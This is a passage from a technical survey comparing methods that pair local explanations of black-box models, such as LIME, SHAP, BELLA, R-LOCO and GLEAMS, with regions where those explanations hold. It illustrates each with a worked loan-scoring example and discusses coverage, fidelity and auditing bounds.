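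They also certified LIME and SHAP explanations on two image and two tabular datasets. LIME's cubes were typically much larger than SHAP's. SHAP usually matched the model exactly at the instance but became inaccurate closer to it, while LIME often had some error at the instance but stayed above the fidelity threshold farther away. In one case, LIME's fidelity at the instance was 0.87, which met the threshold of 0.75, but in another it was below 0.75, so the explanation had no region.

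A certified explanation can save work if it applies to other people. On the home-equity credit data, which has 23 features, Dhurandhar and colleagues covered the whole dataset with about a tenth as many LIME explanations and saved 80% of the queries. However, they required only the top 60% of an applicant's features, as ranked by LIME, to be inside the cube for the applicant to count as covered. When they raised this requirement to 80%, the cubes covered almost nobody else. The reused explanations still met the fidelity threshold on average, but the researchers established this by checking the covered applicants afterwards, not from the certificate.

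Explanations for other applicants inside a region were also more similar to the certified one, sharing 85% of their top five features with it on average, compared with 77% for random applicants outside. This modest difference shows that many explanations in this dataset are similar anyway.

### Boxes and cubes compared

| | Guarantee Regions | Ecertify |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Box with its own limits for each feature | Cube centred on the instance |
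| Loan example, tolerance 0.1 | x1 from 0 to 1, x2 from 0 to 0.55 | x1 from 0.45 to 0.75, x2 from 0.25 to 0.55 |
| Aim | A set share of the volume is accurate | Every point is accurate |
| Statistical support | Purity and confidence set in advance | Bound that depends on the unknown F |
| Queries | About 13,000 to 245,000 on data with 4 to 30 features | At most 10,000 for ten cubes with 1,000 queries each |

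In the loan example, the box covers 55% of applicants and the cube only 9%, because the cube extends the same distance in every direction and has to stop where a change in savings first makes the explanation fail. Using a single distance also means that Ecertify needs fewer queries, since it has only one number to find, however many features there are.

The guarantees are more similar than their aims suggest. If someone fixes a cube in advance and 1,000 uniform queries find no violation, they can be 99% confident that violations fill no more than about 0.46% of it. Like the guarantee for boxes, this one bounds purity and does not rule out violations at individual points. Havasi and colleagues also adjust for the number of boxes they test, while Dhurandhar and colleagues' bound treats the final cube as given.

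Both methods require querying the model at chosen inputs. An outside auditor who sees only past cases needs enough of them to fall inside the region. If one applicant in 10,000 does, the auditor needs about 4.6 million applicants to collect 459 from the region. *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026) supports Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's conclusion that this problem is serious, since typical local explanations may need regions that shrink exponentially with the number of features.

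### SHAP values have no slopes to certify

SHAP values don't predict the output for neighbouring inputs, so Dhurandhar and colleagues convert them into a linear model before certifying it. More than one conversion is possible, and the choice can change both the weights and the region.

The loan applicant's SHAP values are +0.10 for x1 and −0.25 for x2, with a population average of 0.75. One way to convert these values to slopes is to divide each by the feature's distance from its average, +0.1 for x1 and −0.1 for x2, which gives 1 and 2.5. Another is to divide by the feature's own value, 0.6 for x1 and 0.4 for x2, which gives about 0.17 and −0.63. Both linear models return the applicant's correct score of 0.6, but more savings (x2) would raise the score in the first and lower it in the second, while the true local slope for savings is zero.

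With a tolerance of 0.1, the largest cube has a half-width of 0.04 for the first model and about 0.07 for the second, even though the second model gets both slopes wrong. So when SHAP gets a smaller region than LIME, part of the difference may come from the conversion.

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, left Kernel SHAP out of their experiments partly for the same reason. Kernel SHAP also gives every feature a value, and if the small values were dropped to shorten the explanation, the rest would no longer add up to the model's output.

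### An accurate surrogate can have the wrong weights

A certificate limits the difference between two outputs, and surrogates with different weights can have similar outputs in a small region. For the loan applicant, take

g = x1 + ⅔·(x2 − 0.4)

This surrogate gives savings a weight of two-thirds, where the gradient gives zero. With a tolerance of 0.1, its largest cube has a half-width of 0.15, the same as for g = x1. Ecertify would certify both explanations for the same region, although only one correctly shows that a little more saving would change nothing.

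More generally, if the model is linear inside a cube of half-width w and the surrogate matches it at the centre, a tolerance of ε lets the errors in the weights add up to as much as ε/w. A tighter tolerance or a wider region therefore constrains the weights more. Dhurandhar and colleagues' threshold of 0.75 allows an error of 0.25, so in a cube with a half-width of 0.1, a single weight could be off by 2.5.

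Checking more real cases doesn't necessarily help. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) prove in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* that two models can agree on every measure based on their predictions for a population and still differ in their sensitivity to the features. Their example is a feature that is zero for everyone in that population. One model doesn't use it, and the other gives it a large weight that has no effect until someone has a nonzero value. They conclude that detecting this requires access to the model's inner workings. That holds for someone who only sees predictions on the original population. A box or cube search could detect the difference with ordinary queries, but only if it varied that feature.

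Accuracy also doesn't determine what "importance" should mean, since gradients and SHAP values measure different things. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) propose that, at minimum, an attribution should give no importance to a feature that neither affects the output nor has a statistical link to features that do. They show that both LIME and Shapley values for single predictions can break this rule. A surrogate could break it by giving such a feature a small weight and still be well within the tolerance.

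### Making the surrogate match at the instance

If a surrogate is already wrong at the instance, searching for a region afterwards can't fix it, as with the LIME explanation that had no region. Koriche and colleagues prevent this by requiring the surrogate to match the model's output at the instance and to use at most k features. They turn all features into yes-or-no conditions, then fit the weights on altered copies of the instance, where σ controls how rarely each condition changes.

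Koriche and colleagues use these constraints to prove a bound on how much the model's output changes. A copy leaves all k conditions unchanged with probability 1/(1 + e^−σ)^k. When it does, the surrogate gives the same output as for the instance, so its error equals the change in the model's output. Therefore, among copies to which the surrogate gives the instance's output, the model's average squared change is at most (1 + e^−σ)^k times the surrogate's average squared error over all copies. With five conditions, this factor is about 1.9 when σ = 2 and 32 when σ = 0, where copies are spread evenly over all combinations.

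In Koriche and colleagues' experiments, LIME stayed within the limit on features but regularly failed to match the model's output at the instance. MAPLE used too many features and often failed to match the output too. Koriche and colleagues' explanations met both conditions and were better than LIME's at identifying inputs with similar model outputs. LIME sometimes had a lower average error over all copies, because it didn't have to match the model at the instance. The new guarantee covers an average over copies that become rarer with distance from the instance, so the user still doesn't know how far from it the weights apply.

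## Can weights and a region be computed together?

The box and cube searches keep the surrogate fixed, so they can't find out whether slightly different weights would be accurate for more inputs. For the loan applicant at (0.6, 0.4) and a tolerance of 0.1, the gradient's surrogate g = x1 is accurate for savings of up to 0.55. The surrogate

g = x1 + 0.4·x2 − 0.1

is accurate up to 0.625, so it covers 62.5% of applicants instead of 55%. But it gives savings a weight of 0.4, although a little more saving wouldn't change this applicant's score, and it puts the score at 0.66 instead of 0.6. A method that chooses weights and region together has to decide how much accuracy at the instance to give up for a larger region.

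### BELLA fits an equation to similar cases

*BELLA* (Radulovic, Bifet and Suchanek, 2023) looks for a large group of similar cases whose outputs follow a short linear equation. It uses a table of inputs and recorded outputs and never queries the model.

BELLA first ranks all cases by distance from the explained instance. For numeric features, the distance is the sum of the absolute differences, after rescaling each feature to a standard deviation of 1. It then fits an equation to the nearest cases, starting with twice as many cases as features, and repeats the fit with larger groups until it reaches the whole dataset. Each fit drops features that the others almost determine, uses lasso regression to pick a few of the rest, and sets their weights by ordinary least squares.

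To choose among the groups, BELLA scores each fit by

ℜ = 1 − δ/μ

where δ is the average squared error and μ is the average squared error after shuffling the predictions among the cases. A perfect fit scores 1 and a useless one 0. Tiny groups are easy to fit, so BELLA doesn't simply take the highest ℜ. It takes the group with the highest lower confidence bound:

1 − (δ + t·s/√m) / μ

Here m is the number of cases, s is the standard deviation of their squared errors, and t is about 2 for all but the smallest groups. Suppose a group of 20 cases has an ℜ of 0.95, a group of 500 has an ℜ of 0.94, and s equals δ in both. The lower bounds are 0.927 and 0.935, so BELLA picks the larger group despite its slightly worse fit.

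BELLA uses the bound to choose a group, but the bound doesn't guarantee how well the equation will fit new cases. The fit on new cases is likely to be worse because BELLA calculates the bound from the same cases it used to fit the equation, then takes the best of many results. Like R², ℜ depends on how much the outputs vary. For the loan model, the best linear surrogate for the whole population has an ℜ of 0.94, although it is off by up to 0.25. On one of the twelve datasets in the experiments, BELLA chose the entire training set for every test instance, so its explanation was an ordinary, global linear regression.

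### An equation for 476 other customers

The main example in the paper comes from an Iranian telephone company. A black-box model puts one customer's commercial value at $551, and BELLA's equation gives about $558:

value ≈ 458.47 + 190.27·seconds − 102.91·age − 480.08·texts − 17.71·contacts

The features are the time spent on calls, age, the number of text messages and the number of different people called, each measured in standard deviations from the average. Radulovic and colleagues state that the equation applies to this customer and 476 others, about 15% of the dataset.

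The weight on text messages is the largest, but its sign is unclear. The equation has a minus sign, while the chart of the same explanation shows 480.08 without one. The written description calls the effect on this customer's value negative, which fits either sign, depending on whether the customer sends more or fewer texts than average. An analyst who wanted to know whether heavy texters are worth more would get opposite answers from the equation and the chart.

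The count shows how common the pattern is, but another customer can't use it to find out whether the equation applies to them. Radulovic and colleagues considered reporting a box but decided against it because a large box can be almost empty. They think the number of cases better conveys how significant an explanation is, which is reasonable, but the number doesn't show where the boundary is.

BELLA does have a boundary, the distance from the explained customer to the farthest of the 476. With that distance and the scaling of each feature, anyone could check whether a new customer is inside. The region would still be hard to picture, because the distance adds up differences over all 11 features. A customer who matches on the four features in the equation could be outside because of the other seven. The shape also reduces coverage. In the loan example, with a tolerance of 0.1, the largest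 region of this kind for g = x1 is a diamond that covers 4.5% of applicants, compared with 9% for the cube and 55% for the box.

The count doesn't measure how accurate the equation is for the 476 customers either. BELLA already has their recorded outputs, so it could report the typical and largest errors with almost no extra computation.

BELLA's weights describe how outputs differ between similar customers, not necessarily how the model's output would change if one customer changed. If people who phone more also text more, BELLA may drop one of these features and attribute both effects to the other. BELLA has this limitation because it doesn't query the model, but for the same reason it can explain recorded numbers that no model produced, such as house prices. It is also less accurate at the instance, where MAPLE had lower errors on all twelve datasets.

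The equation stops being useful once a change takes the customer out of the region. To explain why the value isn't $1,000, BELLA therefore starts from real customers worth within 5% of $1,000 and fits a new equation around each of them. Each candidate change gives the original customer one of these customers' values for the features in that customer's equation. BELLA favors candidates that involve nearby customers and small average changes. Someone still has to run the model to check that the changed customer would be worth about $1,000.

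### Credit for features that are not in use

Similar inputs can lie on opposite sides of a sharp change in the model, so a group of similar inputs, like BELLA's, may mix two kinds of behaviour. R-LOCO (Amoukou and Brunel, NeurIPS 2025) instead groups inputs by which features matter for them.

Their case against existing methods rests on a model with a switch, s:

f = a + b if s ≤ 0

f = c + d if s > 0

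The features are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and the model never uses a sixth feature, e. For an instance with s = −0.5, only a and b affect the sum, but c still gets a Shapley value of 0.25·c. This is because c comes before s in half of all feature orderings, and at that point the model still has an even chance of using c. By the same reasoning, a gets 0.75·a. If a and b are 0.2 and c and d are 0.8, c gets 0.20 even though the model doesn't use it for this instance, while a, which it does use, gets only 0.15.

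Amoukou and Brunel prove that this can happen in any model made of linear pieces on separate boxes. Whether it is a fault depends on the question. SHAP compares the instance with the whole population, and the model uses c for half of that population, so c can reasonably get credit in that comparison. But that credit would mislead someone who wants to know which features matter at s = −0.5. The theorem concerns features that the model doesn't use for this instance, not features that it never uses. The model never uses e, which gets zero with exact calculation and independent features.

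In an experiment on a version of the model where a and c have no effect anywhere, LIME gave both of them non-zero weights. Small non-zero weights could come from the random sampling of copies alone. More worryingly, in a second experiment on a German credit dataset with 20 features, halving the kernel width reversed the sign of 20% of LIME's weights.

### R-LOCO gives each cluster one set of importances

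R-LOCO trains one predictor on all the features and then, for each feature, another predictor without it. A feature's importance for a case is the increase in error on that case when the feature is left out. R-LOCO clusters cases with similar importances across the features and gives every case its cluster's average. In each half of the switch model, leaving out either of the two features in use raises the average squared error by ⅓, while leaving out either of the other two raises it by 0. The importances therefore separate the two halves, even though the inputs in the two halves look alike except for s.

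The importances have no signs, don't predict anything, and aren't slopes. In a cluster of all the loan applicants with savings below the midpoint, leaving out x1 adds 0.083 to the average squared error. Leaving out x2, savings, adds 0.0625, because a predictor without it would credit these applicants with the average bonus. So x2 looks almost as important as x1, although a small change in savings would not affect the score of anyone well below the midpoint.

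Amoukou and Brunel prove that if a cluster lies entirely within one linear piece of the model, the importances depend only on that piece. The proof doesn't cover features that define the boundaries between pieces, such as savings in the loan model. If some members of the cluster belong to other pieces, the importances are distorted in proportion to those members' share. A user can't observe the pieces directly, but a large spread of importances within a cluster is a warning sign that it spans more than one piece.

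Each method ranked the features for three artificial models, over 50 runs. The table shows how many of the features in use each method placed at the top. The comparison leaves out the switches.

| Method | Linear pieces | Curved pieces | Interactions, two switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO with the correct clusters | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| One cluster for the whole population | 50% | 50% | 50% |
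| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| Shapley values | 41% | 30% | 44% |

R-LOCO's success clearly depends on finding the right clusters. However, the table probably overstates how badly Shapley values do, because the first result for them is hard to believe. Picking two of the five features at random would find 40% of those in use, and ranking the exact values (0.75·a, 0.75·b, 0.25·c and 0.25·d) by size would find about 80%.

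Clustering can also fail completely. If f equals y when x is positive and −y when x is negative, leaving out either feature raises the squared error by y², so the lists are the same in both halves. Amoukou and Brunel propose adding the signed changes in the prediction to the lists, but this doesn't solve the problem in their own example, because both signed changes equal f. The inputs x = −0.5, y = 0.5 and x = 0.5, y = −0.5 are in different halves, but both have an output of −0.5, so their lists are still identical.

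Amoukou and Brunel also tested the methods on real data, using boosted trees on a diabetes dataset and on California house prices. They set the features that each method ranked highest to zero and measured how much the model's error grew. On the diabetes data, the error grew most with R-LOCO's features. On the housing data, R-LOCO was best for the top three features, but a method that looks for regions where several explanation methods agree was slightly better for lower-ranked ones. R-LOCO was also better at identifying features that the model could do without. The test favours R-LOCO somewhat, since R-LOCO defines importance as the error from losing a feature. Setting a feature to zero can also create inputs unlike any in the data.

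R-LOCO represents each region as a cluster. A new input joins the cluster whose members have the smallest total distance from it. The printed formula doesn't divide this total by the number of members, so a cluster of ten members, each at a distance of 1, would be chosen over a cluster of 100 members, each at a distance of 0.2. To make the clusters readable, Amoukou and Brunel trained a decision tree to predict them. For the switch model, the tree's first split was at s = 0. A reader can check an input against such a tree, although it only approximates the clusters.

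Like BELLA, R-LOCO needs only inputs and outputs. It spends most of its time at the start, when it trains one extra predictor per feature. On the housing data, its preparation took 33.5 seconds and its explanations took 0.03 seconds. LIME and SHAP needed almost no preparation, but their explanations took 34.7 and 20.7 seconds. R-LOCO saves time only if the user explains many more instances.

### A few weights that reproduce the output

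The explanations of Koriche and colleagues, which weight at most k yes-or-no conditions and have to match the model's output at the instance x, also define a region. With each condition coded as +1 if true and −1 if false, and w standing for the weights, matching the output means that w·x = f(x). The explanation applies to every input z with the same weighted sum:

w·z = w·x

In their example, a model sets a borrower's interest rate at 8%. The condition "debt is at most 30% of income" is true and has a weight of −0.03. The condition "credit history of at least 10 years" is false and has a weight of −0.11. A false condition's weight is subtracted, so the sum is −0.03 + 0.11 = 0.08. Low debt lowers the rate by 3 percentage points, and the short history raises it by 11. No other combination of true and false conditions gives 0.08, so the explanation applies to everyone with low debt and a short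 history.

The region can be wider than a rule's. If both weights were equal, the sum would be zero for anyone who met either condition but not both. Weights fitted to data rarely cancel exactly, however, so in practice the region nearly always consists of the inputs that match x on all the chosen conditions, as it would for a rule.

The surrogate therefore gives the output for x throughout the region, and the weights describe what happens when an input leaves it. Two errors matter as a result. The *relevance error* measures how much the model's output varies within the region, and the *fidelity error* measures how well the weights predict the output over all altered copies of the instance. The bound described earlier limits the relevance error to (1 + e^−σ)^k times the fidelity error. With seven conditions, this factor is 128 at σ = 0 and about 1.4 at σ = 3. If the fidelity error is 0.02,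 the relevance error is at most 0.028 at σ = 3, but the bound at σ = 0 is 2.56, which is useless because both errors are on a scale from 0 to 1. The tighter bound requires copies very similar to the instance, with each condition changing in less than 5% of them at σ = 3. The bound also works in only one direction, since a region can have a steady output even if the weights predict badly outside it. Searching for a low fidelity error can therefore miss good regions.

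### Why the search uses a substitute

Koriche and colleagues would prefer to minimise the relevance error directly, but they prove that this is NP^PP-hard when the model is a neural network. The label reflects the difficulty of both choosing a few conditions from many and checking even one choice, which means counting how often the output changes over exponentially many inputs.

Their proof starts from a known hard problem, deciding whether some setting of a formula's first few variables makes the formula true for most settings of the rest. Earlier work had shown that finding a good rule is at least as hard as this. The proof extends that result to weights, whose region can combine several rules, including some that x doesn't satisfy. At least one of these rules must have an error no higher than the average for the whole region. The proof also encodes most of the variables, each as the parity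 of k + 1 new ones, so that k conditions can't determine a variable's value. With this construction, a good set of weights exists only if a good rule does. Like the theorem about the largest box, this is a worst-case result and doesn't show that the problem is this hard for typical models.

Minimising the fidelity error is easier, since an ordinary sample of copies is enough to estimate it. Koriche and colleagues use an exact solver that searches for the best k weights, and a faster method that repeatedly lowers the error and then moves to the nearest k weights that reproduce the output. With 149 or more conditions, the solver proved its answer optimal within two minutes on only two of 60 instances. Running on a graphics processor, the faster method never took more than 0.15 seconds, and its results were almost as good. For five weights and 100 conditions, their theorem calls for about 2.9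 million copies to reduce the sampling error to 0.1, but in the experiments the results stopped improving after 1,000 to 5,000.

### Tests against LIME and MAPLE

The experiments used neural networks trained on 16 tabular datasets, with ten instances from each, five weights and σ = 1. LIME failed to match the model's output on all 160 instances, and on one dataset the gap averaged 0.78 on a scale from −1 to 1. MAPLE had the same problem on 84% of the instances and used an average of 598 weights on one dataset, so Koriche and colleagues left it out of the comparison of relevance errors.

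LIME's relevance error was higher than the exact solver's on 15 of the 16 datasets and the same on the other, and the typical ratio was 1.3. On a credit approval dataset, 4.3% of the copies in LIME's region got a different decision from the instance, compared with 0.7% for the solver. On the dataset with the worst results, the figures were 40.5% and 22.5%. A region where more than a fifth of the inputs get a different decision would fail the usual test for an anchor, and nothing in the method prevents such a region. Since fitted weights rarely cancel, the comparison mostly shows that the new methods choose better conditions, not that they weight those conditions better.

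A more serious problem is that most of the copies could not exist. In the California housing data, Koriche and colleagues divide each of eight numeric features into four bins, which gives 32 conditions. They then change each condition independently, so a copy can be in two income bins or in none. At σ = 1, a given feature falls in exactly one bin in only about 40% of copies, and all eight features do so in only about one copy in 1,500. The published errors for this dataset and the bound therefore apply mostly to impossible houses. The limit of five weights also applies to bins rather than features, so several of the five can refer to the same feature. Koriche and colleagues point out this second problem and suggest working with whole features in future.

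### Dividing the whole input space into boxes

The methods so far start from one instance or from a set of past cases. *GLEAMS* (Visani, Stanzione and Garreau, 2024) instead divides the entire input space into boxes in advance and fits a linear model in each. It queries the black-box model at evenly spread points, then repeatedly splits the boxes, each time along one feature. It stops splitting a box when the linear model there has an R² above 0.95 or the box contains too few points. An instance gets the weights of the linear model in its box, and the box is the region.

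The loan model suits this approach because one split at x2 = 0.5 gives two boxes with exact surrogates, x1 below the split and x1 + 2·x2 − 1 above it. The applicant at (0.6, 0.4) gets the weights (1, 0) and a region that covers 50% of applicants. The applicant at (0.6, 0.499), who has the same gradient, can now see how close the boundary is.

For most models, the boxes are less reliable. A high R² does not bound the error, and a box may not even reach an R² of 0.95 if the procedure stops because too few points remain. Visani and colleagues stop at 20 points at most, or fewer if there are few features. A linear model can fit a few points exactly and still be wrong everywhere else in the box.

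They also found that GLEAMS gets worse as the number of features grows. Within each box, they ranked the features by weight and by effect on the model's predictions, then compared the two rankings. For a neural network trained on wine data, the correlation was 0.77, compared with 0.53 for SHAP and 0.51 for LIME. For one trained on house sales, it was −0.19, compared with 0.82 for SHAP. More queries would allow smaller boxes and might improve the correlation. Preparation took about five minutes per dataset, after which each explanation is almost immediate. GLEAMS requires all features to be continuous, so it can't handle a feature such as the purpose of a loan.

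In *MASALA*, Anwar, Griffiths and colleagues build similar boxes from past cases. For each feature separately, they look for ranges in which the model's predictions follow a straight line. They then fit a linear model to the cases that fall in the same range as the instance on every feature. The result resembles LIME's box of bins, but the boundaries depend on how the predictions behave instead of on quartiles.

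Looking at one feature at a time can miss a switch. In Amoukou and Brunel's first model, the average prediction is zero on both sides of s = 0, so a plot of the predictions against s gives no reason to split there. A box can also end up almost empty. With 20 independent features and two equal ranges for each, only about one case in a million would share all of an instance's ranges. Real features are correlated, so the share is usually larger, but one of Anwar and colleagues' datasets has only about 46,000 cases. Their fidelity measure is the surrogate's error at the explained instance, averaged over 20 instances, so it doesn't test whether the weights hold in the rest of the box.

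### Weights from proofs

Formal feature attribution scores each feature by the share of an instance's abductive explanations that contain it. In the loan model, applicants fall into four groups with different feature scores.

| Applicants | Share of applicants | Sets that fix the decision | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 ≥ 0.5, x2 < 0.75 | 37.5% | x1 alone | 1 | 0 |
| x1 ≥ 0.5, x2 ≥ 0.75 | 12.5% | x1 alone; x2 alone | ½ | ½ |
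| x1 < 0.5, x2 ≥ 0.75 | 12.5% | x2 alone | 0 | 1 |
| x1 < 0.5, x2 < 0.75 | 37.5% | x1 and x2 together | 1 | 1 |

Each group is a region in which the scores stay exactly the same, and every set in the table comes with a proof. No other method here offers as strong a guarantee. But the scores only measure how often a feature takes part in fixing the decision. They have no signs, and they don't measure how far a feature moves the output. The last group contains both approvals and refusals, because the decision for these applicants always depends on both features.

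The table was easy to work out because the loan model has only two features. In general, the attribution method returns the scores without these boundaries, so someone would have to compute them separately, for instance by widening each abductive explanation into intervals. Like other proof-based methods, this one needs a formal description of the model, and a single decision can have an enormous number of these explanations. If a model approves anyone who meets at least 11 of 21 conditions, an applicant who meets all 21 has 352,716 abductive explanations, one for each way of choosing 11 conditions. If a program stops before finding them all, it calculates the shares from those it has found, so the scores are only estimates, although each explanation found is still proved.

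## How can the two properties be measured side by side?

Methods that supply both weights and a region are evaluated in different units. BELLA counts the past cases behind its equation, GLEAMS checks the R² in each box, and Koriche and colleagues measure errors over altered copies of the instance. Comparing such explanations requires measuring both accuracy inside the region and the region's size, under the same distribution of inputs.

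### Local loss and local mass

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define one of each for classifiers. Let (R, g) be an explanation of the model f, and let x′ be an input drawn at random from the population. Then

local loss = P( g(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ is in R )

local mass = P( x′ is in R )

The *local loss* is how often the surrogate and the model disagree inside the region. If the model returns a number, a disagreement can mean an error above some tolerance. For a rule, the local loss is one minus the precision. The *local mass* is the region's coverage.

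In the loan example, the applicant is at (0.6, 0.4), and the surrogate g = x1 leaves out the savings term, 2·max(0, x2 − 0.5). With a tolerance of 0.1, the box x2 ≤ 0.55 has a local loss of 0 and a local mass of 55%.

It is easy to minimize the loss or maximize the mass if the other is ignored. A region that contains only the applicant has zero loss but also zero mass. A region that contains all inputs has a mass of 100%, but g = x1 then has a loss of 45%. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg report mass as a property of the explanation and don't treat a larger mass as better, because nobody knows what the ideal mass would be.

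Multiplying the two into a single score doesn't work either. Mass times (1 − loss) is the share of all inputs that are both in the region and accurately described. The box x2 ≤ 0.55 scores 0.55 × 1 = 0.55, and the region of all inputs scores 1 × 0.55 = 0.55. Any region between them gets the same score, so the score doesn't fall when the region grows to include people for whom the surrogate is wrong.

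### A curve of tolerance against coverage

The local loss of a numerical surrogate depends on the tolerance, and readers need different tolerances. A lender checking a borderline case may care about an error of 0.02, while someone who wants a rough picture of the lender's policy could accept 0.25. A curve showing the largest coverage an explanation can reach at each tolerance could serve both. For g = x1 and boxes without exceptions, the largest coverage is 50% plus half the tolerance, up to 100%.

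The table compares this curve with those of two surrogates from earlier examples, one with a small weight on savings and one fitted to the whole population. A dash means the surrogate has no region because its error at the applicant's position is above the tolerance.

| Tolerance | g = x1 | g = x1 + 0.4·x2 − 0.1 | g = x1 + x2 − 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | – | – |
| 0.1 | 55% | 62.5% | – |
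| 0.25 | 62.5% | 72% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 87.5% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each of the three surrogates is the best at some tolerance, so a comparison at a single tolerance can favour any of them. A small change in tolerance can also sharply change a surrogate's coverage. The third surrogate covers all applicants at 0.25 but only 48% at 0.24, because its error reaches 0.25 at the midpoint of the savings scale.

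The curve also depends on how many exceptions the reader allows. With a tolerance of 0.1 and exceptions for up to 5% of the inputs in the region, the box for g = x1 extends to x2 = 0.579 and covers 58% of applicants instead of 55%.

Anyone who can query the model can estimate such a curve. They would draw a large sample of inputs and record the surrogate's error on each, then use half the sample to choose a box for each tolerance and the other half to check the boxes. The 50,000 test inputs that Shrestha and colleagues drew for each explanation would be plenty in the loan example. If the model has many features, few sampled inputs may fall in the smaller boxes, which would then need samples of their own.

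Koriche and colleagues come close to plotting a curve by repeating their experiments at different values of σ, which controls how similar the altered copies are to the instance. As the copies became more similar to the instance, the measured error within the region and the proved bound on it both improved. The exception was COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending, where none of the explanations they tested had much local structure to capture.

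However, σ can't be used in place of coverage. An explanation with five conditions applies to copies that leave all five unchanged, which is 3% of copies at σ = 0 and 78% at σ = 3. The conditions are the same in both cases, so they describe the same real people.

### How shape and distribution change the score

At a tolerance of 0.1, the largest box for g = x1 covers 55% of applicants, while the largest square centred on the applicant covers only 9%. This difference is due entirely to the shape of the region.

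The gap grows quickly with more features. Suppose the lender also records eight features that the model doesn't use, each uniform between 0 and 1, and the applicant is near the middle of each. The largest box still covers 55% of applicants. The largest cube has sides of 0.3 in all ten dimensions, so it covers 0.3¹⁰, or about six applicants in a million. If one study reports the coverage of boxes and another the coverage of cubes, most of the difference between their results may come from the shapes.

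Coverage also changes with the population. If 90% of real applicants have savings of at most 0.55, the same box covers 90% of them. The surrogate's local loss over all applicants then falls from 45% to 10%, even though the model and the explanation are the same. A coverage figure should therefore be reported with both the shape of the region and the distribution used to measure it. For most purposes, that should be the distribution of the people who will receive the explanations.

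### LEAF and the measures that came before coverage

In 2021, *To trust or not to trust an explanation* introduced LEAF, a software package that scores linear explanations such as those of LIME and SHAP on five properties.

- Conciseness is the number of features the explanation keeps.
- Local fidelity is how well the surrogate's classifications match the model's on random inputs around the instance.
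- Local concordance is how close the surrogate's output is to the model's at the instance itself, using only the features it keeps.
- Reiteration similarity is how much the chosen features overlap when the method runs again on the same instance.
- Prescriptivity tests the weights as advice. LEAF finds the nearest point where the surrogate's prediction would switch class, then checks how close the model's output there is to the real boundary.

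Prescriptivity can expose misleading weights. For the refused loan applicant at (0.2, 0.3), the population-wide surrogate g = x1 + x2 − 0.25 implies that raising both features by 0.125 would reach the approval score of 0.5, but the true score would be only 0.325. The gradient's surrogate, g = x1, correctly implies that x1 has to rise to 0.5.

In the main example, LIME and SHAP explain a random forest's prediction that someone is a frequent caffeine user, each keeping four of the model's ten features. LIME had the higher local fidelity, at 0.762 against 0.375, but SHAP had the higher local concordance, at 0.949 against 0.78. SHAP also did better on prescriptivity and selected the same features on every run. It was less stable on datasets with more features, where it has to sample combinations of features instead of trying them all.

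None of the five scores measures a region. LEAF computes local fidelity on points sampled around the instance, with the same spread in each feature as the training data. With ten features, a typical point is about three standard deviations from the instance, so SHAP's low score could mean that its surrogate fails near this person or only far away. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* acknowledges that the score depends on how the points are sampled and could favour LIME, which fits its surrogate to similar points.

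Later work addresses parts of this problem. Dhurandhar and colleagues search for the distance at which fidelity fails. Koriche and colleagues require perfect concordance instead of scoring it, and note that more samples reduce the error of their own explanations but can't fix LIME's failure to match the model at the instance.

### Testing the weights against a known answer

Local loss and local mass can't show that the weights are right, because surrogates with different weights can be equally accurate on a small region. Checking the weights requires a model whose true attributions are known.

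Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, built such models by adding up separate effects, each a function of one or more features. The true contribution of an effect is the amount it adds to the output. An effect that combines two features, such as x1·x2, has no single correct split between them, so Carmichael and Scheirer compare its contribution with the sum of what the explanation assigns to both features. A separate score measures how much of this grouping was necessary, because an explanation that put everything into one group would otherwise look perfect.

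The error in an explanation is the cosine distance between the features' true contributions and those given in the explanation, which is 0 if the two point in the same direction and 1 if they are unrelated. For an additive model of home-equity credit data, the error was 0.003 for SHAP, 0.949 for LIME and 0.962 for MAPLE. For a neural network with an additive structure on the same data, the errors were 0.001, 0.193 and 0.270, respectively. Errors generally grew with the number of features and interactions. Across seven pairs of models and datasets, the rank correlation between a method's accuracy in reproducing the model's output and the error in its contributions ranged from 0.2 to 1.0, so this accuracy is an unreliable guide to whether the contributions are right.

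However, the definition of a true contribution favors SHAP. The loan applicant's SHAP values are +0.10 and −0.25. Carmichael and Scheirer add back each effect's average, here 0.50 and 0.25, which gives 0.60 and 0, the exact amounts that x1 and savings add to the score. This works for any additive model with independent features, provided the SHAP values are computed exactly.

For LIME and MAPLE, the test multiplies each weight by the feature's value, which can make a perfect surrogate look wrong. For the applicant at (0.9, 0.9), the surrogate x1 + 2·x2 − 1 matches the model exactly for everyone with savings of at least 0.5. The test would give savings a contribution of 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, but the true contribution is 0.8. The difference comes from the intercept of −1, which is not assigned to any feature.

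An earlier test by Guidotti used gradients as the ground truth instead. Carmichael and Scheirer object that a feature can have a negative gradient and still make a positive contribution. That is true, but it only shows that gradients and contributions measure different things. A test against known attributions has to use the meaning of "importance" that the explanation is meant to measure. Even then, as Carmichael and Scheirer say, it can identify bad methods but can't prove that a method is faithful on every model.

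### What an outside auditor can check

Customers and consumer groups usually can't query the model, so they can't run most of these tests. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg study what customers could learn by pooling their cases. An auditor receives n inputs drawn at random from the population, along with the model's output and the explanation for each, including its region. The auditor uses these to estimate the *explainability loss*, the share of instances whose local loss is at least some threshold γ. Suppose one company's explanations each fail on 5% of their region, while 5% of another company's explanations fail completely and the rest don't fail at all. The average local loss is the same for both, but with γ = 0.1, the explainability loss is 0 for the first company and 5% for the second.

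The auditor can check an explanation only against other people in the sample who fall in its region. Among 1,000 loan applicants, about 550 are in the box for g = x1 and about 90 are in the square. If a region covers one applicant in a million, the sample will almost certainly contain nobody else from it.

Let λ be the smallest local mass of any explanation, and let η be the larger of the auditor's two margins of error, one on the threshold and one on the estimated share. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for every auditor there is a model and a set of explanations for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time if

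n ≤ c₀ / ( η · λ^(1 − c₁η) )

where c₀ and c₁ are constants. For a small η, the data needed therefore grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. This holds for nearly any population, and even if every explanation is as simple as a box with one label, like an anchor.

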